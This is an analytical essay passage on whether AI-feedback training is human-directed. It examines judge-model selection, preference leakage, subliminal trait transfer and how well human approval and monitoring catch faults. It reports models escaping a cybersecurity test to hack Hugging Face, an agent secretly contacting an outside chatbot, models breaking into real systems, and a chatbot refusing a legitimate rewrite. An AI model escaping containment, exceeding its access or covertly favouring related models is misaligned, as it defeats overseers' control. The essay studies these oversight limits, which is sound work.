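Other experiments instead keep the model the same and change the text, and they show that the text matters too. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions for robots, all applied by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With no constitution, the model gave the desired answer 83.6 percent of the time under normal conditions but only 33.6 percent under adversarial ones, an average of 58.6. (The question was also vaguer in this test, which put the model at a disadvantage.) The best constitution raised the average to 84.3 percent, and longer ones generally did better. The constitutions apparently helped mostly under adversarial conditions, since the model already did well under normal ones.

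The best constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. But shorter constitutions can also work, since *C3AI* reports an effective one that kept only 15 of its original 58 principles.

Clifford and colleagues tested how well their two ways of applying a list of principles reproduced preference labels that the method hadn't seen. The model that read the whole list matched 64.5 percent of the labels, and the vote count matched 60.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the model reading the whole list was adding criteria the list had missed and settling conflicts by its own background preferences. After they improved the principles, the two methods scored 65.5 and 64.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Better-written principles therefore left the judge less to add, at least when combining them. A model still had to decide what each principle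 meant, so even the vote count depended on the model's training.

### Human writing and human upbringing

A defender of the human-direction argument can reply that the judge's values are human values, because it learned about cruelty and fairness from novels, court rulings, advice columns and online arguments, nearly all written by people. The judge can label an insult harmful without being told to because people have said many times that such insults are harmful. On this view, AI feedback is a way of drawing on the judgment of a very large number of human authors.

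The judge's values come from human writing, but that doesn't show that people directed the training, because the same body of writing contains opposite values. Young's harmful constitution works because people also wrote in praise of manipulation and violence, and a model trained on that constitution would be drawing on human writing too. If human origin were enough, almost any training of a language model would count as human-directed, including training by the research agent told to "make the next model more capable". People whose past decisions shaped the training text, such as a forum moderator who deleted a comment in 2014, weren't deciding how a chatbot should answer a question about wifi.

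Another reply is that human raters also bring influences the developer didn't select. A rater told to choose the less harmful answer draws on what she learned from her parents, her schooling and perhaps her religion, none of which is in her instructions. People disagree about hard cases too, as AI judges do. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis. The chatbot refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, because a conscientious employee may push back against a request. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't, because the user was entitled to have her own family's text reworked. The researchers acknowledge that such readings are subjective for humans as well, and two raters could easily disagree about this one.

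The comparison with human raters rebuts the claim that training is human-directed only if the instructions contain everything needed to judge an answer, since no instructions do. But unlike a judge model's choice, a rater's choice is still a person's judgment of that particular answer, whatever shaped it.

Raters also differ, and some of their disagreement shows up in the labels, whereas a single judge applies one mixture of values to every comparison. A rule such as "be safe" could mean refusing almost everything, and a single judge's prior leanings can decide whether it is read that way. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a method for training models to act consistently with their own explanations, tries to reduce this problem with a jury of judges. A jury helps less if all its members were trained on much the same text.

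Both replies leave a gap. People wrote the values into the training data, and other people wrote the word "harmful" into a constitution, but nobody chose which of those values the judge model would apply when it read that word. That was determined in pretraining, as a by-product of learning to predict text. This doesn't change who is responsible, and people still have some control because they can edit the constitution and try again. But it is a serious problem for the claim that people's judgments determined the labels.

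The gap may be narrower now than in 2023. Kundu and colleagues used a raw pretrained model as the judge, whereas the Claude models that now produce training data were themselves trained using earlier constitutions. People therefore had some influence on the values these newer judges apply, although AI judges also helped interpret those earlier constitutions.

Developers can also select values case by case. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes having AI judges from different companies apply a constitution to real conversations, then examining where they disagree. When a person spots a wrong verdict, they might say that a message "should not be flagged, it is professional criticism". An AI model then revises the constitution to match, and the person accepts or rejects the revision. Each correction replaces a decision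 that came from the judge's training with a person's decision, though someone has to notice the original decision first.

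## Choosing and checking the judge model

The second premise of the human-direction argument is that people choose the judge. This is nearly always true in a minimal sense, because someone at the developer has to pick a model. Picking the model could also mean deciding how responses are judged, if the judge brings much of its standard from its own training. A developer that tried two candidates and rejected one as too prudish would have made a real decision about thousands of labels. But to make that kind of decision, the developer has to know how the candidates judge, which it can only learn by checking them.

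### How a developer picks a judge

The developer gives each candidate model a prompt and runs it on comparisons that people have already labelled. It measures how often the candidate picks the same response as the person, and compares that rate with how often people agree with one another. If a candidate does badly, the developer changes the prompt or tries another model.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues describe roughly this procedure at Google. They tried up to eleven prompts on three tasks, with 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each. Some prompts only asked which response was better, while others gave detailed instructions, included worked examples or had the judge reason first. The table shows how often the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 matched the human labels.

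| Task | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 69.8% | 78.0% |
| Helpfulness in conversation | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Harmlessness in conversation | 69.2% | 72.1% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 matched only 62.7 percent of the labels, which is the drop that Young cites. The judges also favoured responses partly for their position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

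Human raters in an earlier study agreed with one another on 73 to 77 percent of the summary comparisons, so the judge's 78 percent looks excellent. That figure is slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on summaries where the human rater was very confident. Still, training on AI feedback worked. For summaries and helpfulness, people liked the model trained on AI feedback about as much as the one trained on human feedback. They rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model.

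These are old models, and today's judges would probably do better on the same tasks. But changing the prompt can still make the same model judge very differently. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered weak, and passed every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the weak ones but passed only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. Such a test lets people decide how harsh the judge should be, which is a good example of human control, but it requires experts to label the proposals first.

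### Judging work that experts find hard

Sometimes every available candidate judge fails the check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models could choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. A judge would have to make similar choices if AI systems ran much of the research on their own training.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77 percent of the time.

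The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the correct proposal 60 percent of the time, and the other models were statistically no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 was correct 69 percent of the time on pairs of proposals written for different questions, where that mistake matters less.

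With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. Another suggested letting the models debate, because the researchers could discuss their views. The gap might therefore shrink with a better set-up, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

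Two of the models that scored near chance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Overall ability therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a model judges a particular kind of work. A developer who picked a judge by its general scores could easily have chosen worse here than one who had checked how well each model judged this kind of work.

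The human labels also needed a lot of work. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. A developer who used those first impressions to choose a judge would have learned almost nothing from the check.

### Favouring related models

A judge that does well on average can still bring in preferences that nobody chose. One is self-preference, also called egocentric bias, in which a model rates its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work which found that models can recognise their own writing and prefer it.

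Self-preference matters less for the 2022 version of constitutional AI because both responses in each pair came from the same model. The judge couldn't favour one for its authorship, although it could still favour whichever sounded more like its own writing. The bias is a bigger worry when a judge compares different models or helps decide whether a new model is better than an old one.

Preference leakage is a less direct version of the same problem. One model writes training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge related to the first model overrates the student. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge these students against one another.

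To measure the bias, let *W*ᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins when model *j* is the judge, where student *i* learned from model *i*. The leakage score for a pair of models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

where $\bar W_i$ is student *i*'s average win rate under the two judges. Suppose the GPT-4o student wins 60 percent of its contests with the Gemini student when GPT-4o judges, but only 40 percent when Gemini does. Its average is 50 percent, and its own teacher put it 10 points above that, a fifth of the average. The same holds for the Gemini student, so the score is 20 percent.

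With Mistral 7B as the student, the actual score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't appear with every pair. The next table uses GPT-4o and Gemini to show how the bias depends on the judge's relation to the model that produced the training data.

| Relation | What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Written answers | 23.6% |
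| The data's author had learned from the judge | Written answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | Written answers | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | Written answers | 2.8% |
| Same model | Preference labels only | 5.2% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to AI feedback. The students first learned from human-written answers, and GPT-4o or Gemini then only labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained the students on these labels by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. Labels alone passed on some of the bias, but less than a quarter as much as model-written answers did. Anthropic's recent pipelines, in which Claude writes and rewrites the answers, are probably more exposed to preference leakage than the 2022 labelling phase was.

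The students were Mistral and Qwen models, which didn't share a base model with any of the judges. They seem to have picked up mostly style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent (this test used a newer Gemini). Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on subjective questions, which a constitution mostly deals with.

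This mainly makes the second premise harder to check. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers and then has another Claude model judge the result, the judge may rate it too highly. The developer could use a judge from an unrelated model family, but that judge would reflect another company's choices and whatever values it had picked up in pretraining.

### Traits that pass through numbers

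A reader could look for traces of style, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the usual design, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises, researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

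Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) explains their reasoning. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's have moved, whatever the outputs are about. If they start from different weights, there is no particular reason for the student's weights to move that way.

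Later experiments mostly support this, but not entirely.

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. A Qwen student that learned from a cat-loving OLMo model named cats in 1.2 percent of its answers, down from 2.0 percent.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on an ability, counting letters, through answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base as the teacher improved from about 27 to 59.8 percent, whereas in a test with a student from another family, accuracy didn't improve.
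- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, but before training it had never done so in 1,000 answers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studied models that had only been pretrained and found transfer even between models that didn't share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. It also disputes the claim that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. A shared base, then, makes the effect much stronger but is probably not essential when the student learns from text.

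In all of these experiments the teacher wrote the training data. A judge that only labels responses has a much narrower channel, since each label merely records which of two responses won. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether that is enough. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge with a prompt about loving cats scored each sequence *y* by

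$$\Delta s(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log P(y \mid \text{neutral})$$

A number sequence scores high if the judge's preference for cats makes it more likely to generate that sequence. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on these labels with DPO. The student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When the researchers reversed the labels, it fell by 7.9 points. The result was similar for lions, but the preference for pandas barely changed.

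So labels alone can transmit a trait, at least between two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. But the formula subtracts everything except the effect of loving cats, and no developer would label data that way. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two sequences and used its probabilities for each to set the label, much as in the 2022 method, the effect was weak and inconsistent, and for cats it reversed.

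*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using the judge's whole score as the reward. The students, which had 1 to 1.7 billion weights, wrote numbers or made-up words. Each judge was a version of the student's own base model that favored one animal, and its score was the probability it assigned to the student's text. Kim and Choi compared each student with a matching student whose judge favored a different animal.

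The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal pair and set-up. The shifts were small, typically changing the odds between the two animals' names by about 7 percent. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that this part caused it. They detected no transfer in any single combination when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger model of either family.

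The same thing happened with manners. Judges that preferred harsh or rude answers scored meaningless strings, and some Qwen students then described themselves as slightly harsher or ruder. Six of the twelve combinations produced a detectable shift, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference. The effect is too erratic to be a good way to control a model deliberately, but it can still give a model a trait that nobody chose.

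Kim and Choi also replaced "You love" with "You hate" in the judge's prompt. Across six combinations, love transferred in five and hate in three, with transfer measured as a shift toward the named animal in both cases. Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name merely appearing in the prompt. A principle that warns a judge against preachiness also puts that word in its prompt, but nobody seems to have tested whether this has a similar effect.

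Nobody has shown any of this in a full constitutional pipeline with a large model, where the judge assesses meaningful answers against a principle. It is still a concern, because the effect is strongest when the judge and the trained model share a base or much of their training. A company that trains Claude with Claude, or GPT with GPT, is likely to pick such a judge.

### One model as judge and trained model

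Some methods remove the separation altogether. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues had a model score answers from 1 to 10 and used those scores to train an exact copy of it. They didn't take the number the judge would have written. They averaged over all ten, weighted by the probability *P*(*i*) that the judge gave to each:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the judge gives equal probability to 7 and 8, the score is 7.5. People preferred the trained copy's answers to the original's 66 percent of the time. The researchers call this "strict" self-improvement, although the judge stayed fixed while the copy changed.

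Yuan and colleagues at Meta let the judge change as well in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them by a written rubric, and trains on the best and worst. The improved model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. Both its answers and its judging got better over the rounds, though the answers also grew much longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a successor from the same year, also has the model judge its own judgments, so that training improves the judging directly.

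This weakens the second premise. People choose the first judge, but each later judge comes from the previous round of training. A developer could still choose the later judges by stopping after every round to test the new one against human labels. If it runs the rounds without these tests, it has chosen only the procedure that determines each later judge.

Anthropic's constitution covers the related case in which Claude works on other models. Under its rules, Claude should evaluate them as instructed and without special leniency, even when they are its own copies or successors. When Claude helps develop a model, it should shape the model only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them, without steering it towards Claude's own view of what training should aim for or trying to preserve Claude's own traits.

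Anthropic's rules are sensible against deliberate favouritism, but they can't do much about a bias the judge can't detect. A judge could follow them faithfully and still favour models related to it. When Li and colleagues asked their judges to identify responses from their own students, the judges did no better than guessing. A far smaller model that the researchers had trained for the purpose told the three groups of students apart 82 percent of the time.

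### Relying on an instrument one doesn't understand

A good reply to all this is that people rely on many instruments whose workings they don't know. A cook can trust an oven thermometer without knowing any physics, because she can put it in boiling water and see whether it reads 100 degrees. Similarly, if a judge model gives the right labels on a sample where people know the answers, its inner workings shouldn't matter much.

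The reply works where a similar check exists. In one test using comparisons that people had labelled, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured models related to it 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly marked them down. Changing the prompt didn't help, but correcting the scores using a separate sample reduced the difference to 7.3 points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes similar work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and can guarantee, under certain conditions, that the result recovers human preferences.

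But water boils at the same temperature whoever is cooking. When the question is whether an answer is cruel or condescending, the only available standard is other people's judgment, and people disagree. It is possible to allow for disagreement if it is just noise. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, which a human rater picks with probability *q* and the judge with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, two raters agree with probability *h*, and the judge agrees with a rater with probability *m*:

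$$h = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad m = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Put in the figures for summaries, with *h* at 0.75 and *m* at 0.78, and *q* comes out at about 0.85 and *a* at about 0.90. The judge would be more accurate than the people checking it. (It had the easier comparisons, so this is generous.)

However, the calculation needs both assumptions, and neither is safe for questions about values. If the judge and the raters both overrate long, confident answers, their mistakes aren't independent, and their agreement overstates the judge's accuracy. And if two raters disagree about whether a joke is cruel, there may be no right answer.

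Human labels can also be the wrong standard for a particular constitution. A judge that faithfully applied the 2022 principles should have disagreed with the crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers. A developer who chose the judge that agreed most with the crowdworkers' labels might have picked one that followed the constitution less well. The proper check is to have people who know the constitution label new cases by it, which is slow and costs some of the money that AI feedback was supposed to save.

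A judge's average accuracy can hide a consistent fault. If 30 of 1,000 sampled comparisons are about religion, a judge that gets all 30 wrong and everything else right scores 97 percent, while one that makes 50 scattered mistakes scores 95 percent. The first looks better, but training on its labels would teach the model a consistent error about religion, whereas the second judge's scattered mistakes would largely cancel out.

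Training also changes the answers the judge has to score. Lee and colleagues note that a preference model goes stale because it learned from the starting model's answers, and the trained model's answers drift away from them. Scoring each answer directly with the judge avoids stale labels, but people still checked the judge on answers from before the drift. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by favouring whatever the judge overrates.

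For traits that pass through scores, Kim and Choi propose a check that doesn't need human labels. Before training, the developer tells the judge to favour each disposition on a list and then its opposite, and measures whether this changes the judge's scores in a way that would push the student. In their experiments, the check identified some of the combinations where nothing would transfer and predicted which way the others would start to move. A developer could then change the judge's prompt or replace the judge.

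That gives people more control over a judge they don't fully understand, and it makes the second premise more than a formality. But people can only test for the dispositions they have listed. Rudeness and harshness are easy to think of, while people are much less likely to list a slight preference that nobody at the company has noticed, such as one for answers that defer to experts or for one side of an argument.

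## What human approval of a training run covers

The third premise of the human-direction argument is that people approve the training run. Someone nearly always does, if only because a large run uses expensive computers. But "the run" can mean the plan or its outcome, and a person can approve the plan without knowing much about the outcome.

In AI feedback, a person who signs off on a constitution, a judge model, a set of prompts and a training method approves a way of producing labels, but not the labels themselves, few if any of which exist yet. Similarly, a publisher who hires a translator has approved a way of getting a translation, but to approve the translation itself she has to read it and know both languages. Once the labels exist, there may be hundreds of thousands of them, and testing the model trained on them is much quicker than reading them.

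### What an approver can see and stop

| When | What an approver can look at | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The constitution, the judge's prompt and the results of checking the judge | How the judge will decide cases unlike those in the check |
| Before or during | A sample of labels | Patterns that are too rare to show up or that nobody counts |
| During | The reward curve, which plots the model's average score over time | Whether the answers deserve their higher scores |
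| During | Alerts from monitoring systems | Faults that nobody built an alert for |
| After | Evaluations of the trained model | Behaviour outside the tests, and which labels caused a fault |

With the 2022 method, a person could have read some labels before reinforcement learning began, but when an AI judge scores answers directly, the scores don't exist until training is under way.

A rising reward curve means that the model is getting better at earning points, but its answers may not be improving. The curve would presumably have looked fine while Bai and colleagues' over-trained models were picking up their stock phrases, because those phrases earned points.

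An approver knows least about the results of a training run before it starts, when she can ask for a different principle or a different judge at little cost. During the run, she can halt the job and perhaps go back to a saved copy of the weights. Afterwards, she can refuse to release the model or order another run, which may be very expensive.

### Reading a sample of the labels

A hypothetical developer's judge has produced 200,000 preference labels. At a minute each, reading them all would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. That is possible, since people labelled about two-thirds as many comparisons for the 2022 paper. But a developer willing to pay for that much reading would have little need for the judge.

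The developer reads a random 1 percent instead. That is 2,000 labels, which takes about 33 hours, and suppose the reviewer finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the labels were bad, the chance of drawing 2,000 good ones would be about (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 2,000 times. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the usual upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015$$

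The developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 300 of the 200,000 labels, or 0.15 percent, are bad. That is an impressive result for a week's work, and 300 scattered mistakes would probably do little harm.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad label she sees. But people tend to accept what a machine has already decided (automation bias), and a reviewer is less suspicious after passing 1,400 labels in a row. If she notices only half of the bad labels, the bound doubles to about 600. The developer could hide the judge's choice, have the reviewer choose for herself, and then compare the two. This is a better check, but it also finds many disagreements in which neither choice is wrong.

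Those disagreements matter because a judge can favor one kind of answer without making any mistakes. Suppose that in 60,000 of the comparisons, one answer helps the user directly while the other gives the same help and suggests seeing a professional. Both are acceptable. The people who wrote the constitution would have picked the second answer about half the time, but the judge picks it 70 percent of the time. The more cautious answer therefore wins 12,000 more comparisons than it would have if they had done the judging. The reviewer, who checks whether each label is acceptable, approves every one and reports that at most 300 are bad.

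Her sample does contain the evidence. It includes roughly 600 of these pairs, and the cautious answer wins about 420 of them. An even split would be 300, and chance would rarely move the number by more than 25. But she will notice this only if she thinks to count professional referrals and knows that the authors would have preferred an even split. If the slant instead affects only answers about trade unions, and the full set has 400 such comparisons, the sample will contain about four, too few for counting to reveal it.

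Adding reviewers wouldn't necessarily help either. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish between mistakes reviewers miss because they are fallible and mistakes they miss because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure. Further review can make up for fallibility but not for a lack of understanding. A second reader might catch a bad label that the first passed while tired, but both will pass a pattern of cautious answers if neither knows it is a fault.

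The slant can also spread to conversations of other kinds, as Askell and colleagues feared with their rule about professional help.

### Oversight, control and box-ticking

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish oversight from control, which regulations often treat as the same thing. Control, in their sense, operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. A sandbox that cuts a model off from the internet is control, and so is a shutdown procedure. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or happens after the event, and it mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. It can prevent a failure only if someone can also act on what it finds. (Their "control" is narrower than the sense used so far, in which people have control if they could have changed the result.)

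On these definitions, approving a training plan is mostly oversight. How effective that oversight is depends on how the developer has set up the approval. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person's job is to approve a decision that a computer has in effect already made. Nobody designed the system to use her judgment, so her presence only gives the appearance of oversight. Approval of a training run would fit this description if the launch date were already public and nobody had planned for a refusal.

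Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where machines make a product and a person inspects it. A manager can describe the same factory as an automated line with a separate inspector or as a single system with a human in the loop. A developer who describes AI feedback as a process with "a human in the loop" is also choosing a description, and that choice doesn't affect what the inspector can notice. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential to any oversight, and they want developers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is enough.

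Some people doubt that humans can meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the programmers working on the software often don't understand what a change will do. A training run is probably even harder to oversee. A programmer can at least read the changed line, but nobody can read a change in billions of weights and see that the model has become more deferential.

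### Safety reviews at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much more demanding form of approval, in which developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require.

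卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes the approval process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected job pauses automatically. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

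This review is more than a formality. A single veto is enough to block approval, so a doubtful reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others, and the dissent report gives at least one person the task of disagreeing. But the leaders mainly review an argument about the procedure. The part of the guidelines closest to the labels is a set of checks on training data, which combines automated review, human review and adjustments to the graders. AI agents also look for faulty training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. Human reviewers could find a slant in a judge's labels, but only if they read enough of them and knew what to count.

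IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, if a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should also be able to identify everything it was later used for, such as generating data or grading. With AI feedback, a developer that discovers in November that its judge had a fault in June needs to know which models learned from that judge before it can repair them.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff and release to the public. According to the Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards,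 which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

These reviews happen as a model moves towards wider use, so they may never reach a model that only labels data. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, applies its risk process to models released outside the company and to internal models only in some cases. A model that labels data could influence a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people without being released. Reviewers would then see its influence only through the chatbot's test results.

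OpenAI can also stop a run quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including the sampling of answers for training. The output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if the central system goes down.

Deciding to stop a training run can take much longer than noticing a problem. On September 20, 2026, an agent working on a search task during training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. That incident had a clear sign, an internet connection from a place that shouldn't have had one. A judge that slightly overrates cautious answers gives no such sign, so it would be unlikely to trigger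 an alert.

OpenAI contains models so strictly during research partly because training involves many actions that no person looks at one by one. The company therefore doesn't present its approval of a run as covering every action in it.

### What reviewers could establish at Anthropic

Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents gives an idea of the scale. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases where the model had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then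 reviewed.

Reading the flagged transcripts alone, at a minute each, would have taken one person about 75 years of full-time work. Using Claude was the only practical way to cover them, and the wider search found no further cases as serious. But anyone who relied on the result was relying on a model to review the behaviour of related models. An approver who uses another model to check a judge's labels is in the same position, and preference leakage gives her some reason to worry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks.

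Outside reviewers can check whether a company's approval rests on good evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would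 detect a higher risk if one existed.

That finding makes the third premise harder to defend. An approver may be right to release a model because it is too weak to do much damage, but her approval doesn't confirm that the training gave the model the values in the constitution.

Access has improved since then. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers saw extensive private data and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be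 interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even people with very good access can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that the developer set in advance.

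### The power to stop and retrain

Someone who argues that the training is human-directed can reply that people don't have to approve every label. If people can stop the run, discard the model and train another one, they control the result even if they rarely do any of these things.

OpenAI has used this power. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had halted parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. These decisions are good evidence of human control because they put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its competitors.

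They were responses to break-ins and unauthorised connections, though. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers commonly promise to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. No developer seems to have announced that it stopped a run because the judge was interpreting a principle in a way its writers hadn't intended. Perhaps this often happens without an announcement, since fixing a bad grader is ordinary engineering. But people can only stop a run over problems they know about, and the sampling example shows how 12,000 biased labels can pass a careful check.

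Approvers also need time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. A reviewer with two days can't spend 33 hours on a sample of labels, let alone ask the constitution's writers about 600 pairs.

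Even with enough time, the person approving the run must be competent to assess what she reads. Almost anyone can tell when an answer is rude, but even the experts in *TASTE* often disagreed at first about research proposals, so one expert's approval of a judge's verdict on a proposal would be weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Finally, somebody has to be willing to refuse approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the July attack, and that the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the way OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is one side of a disputed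 case. Still, the veto and the dissent report in the September guidelines can work only if the people who use them expect to keep their jobs.

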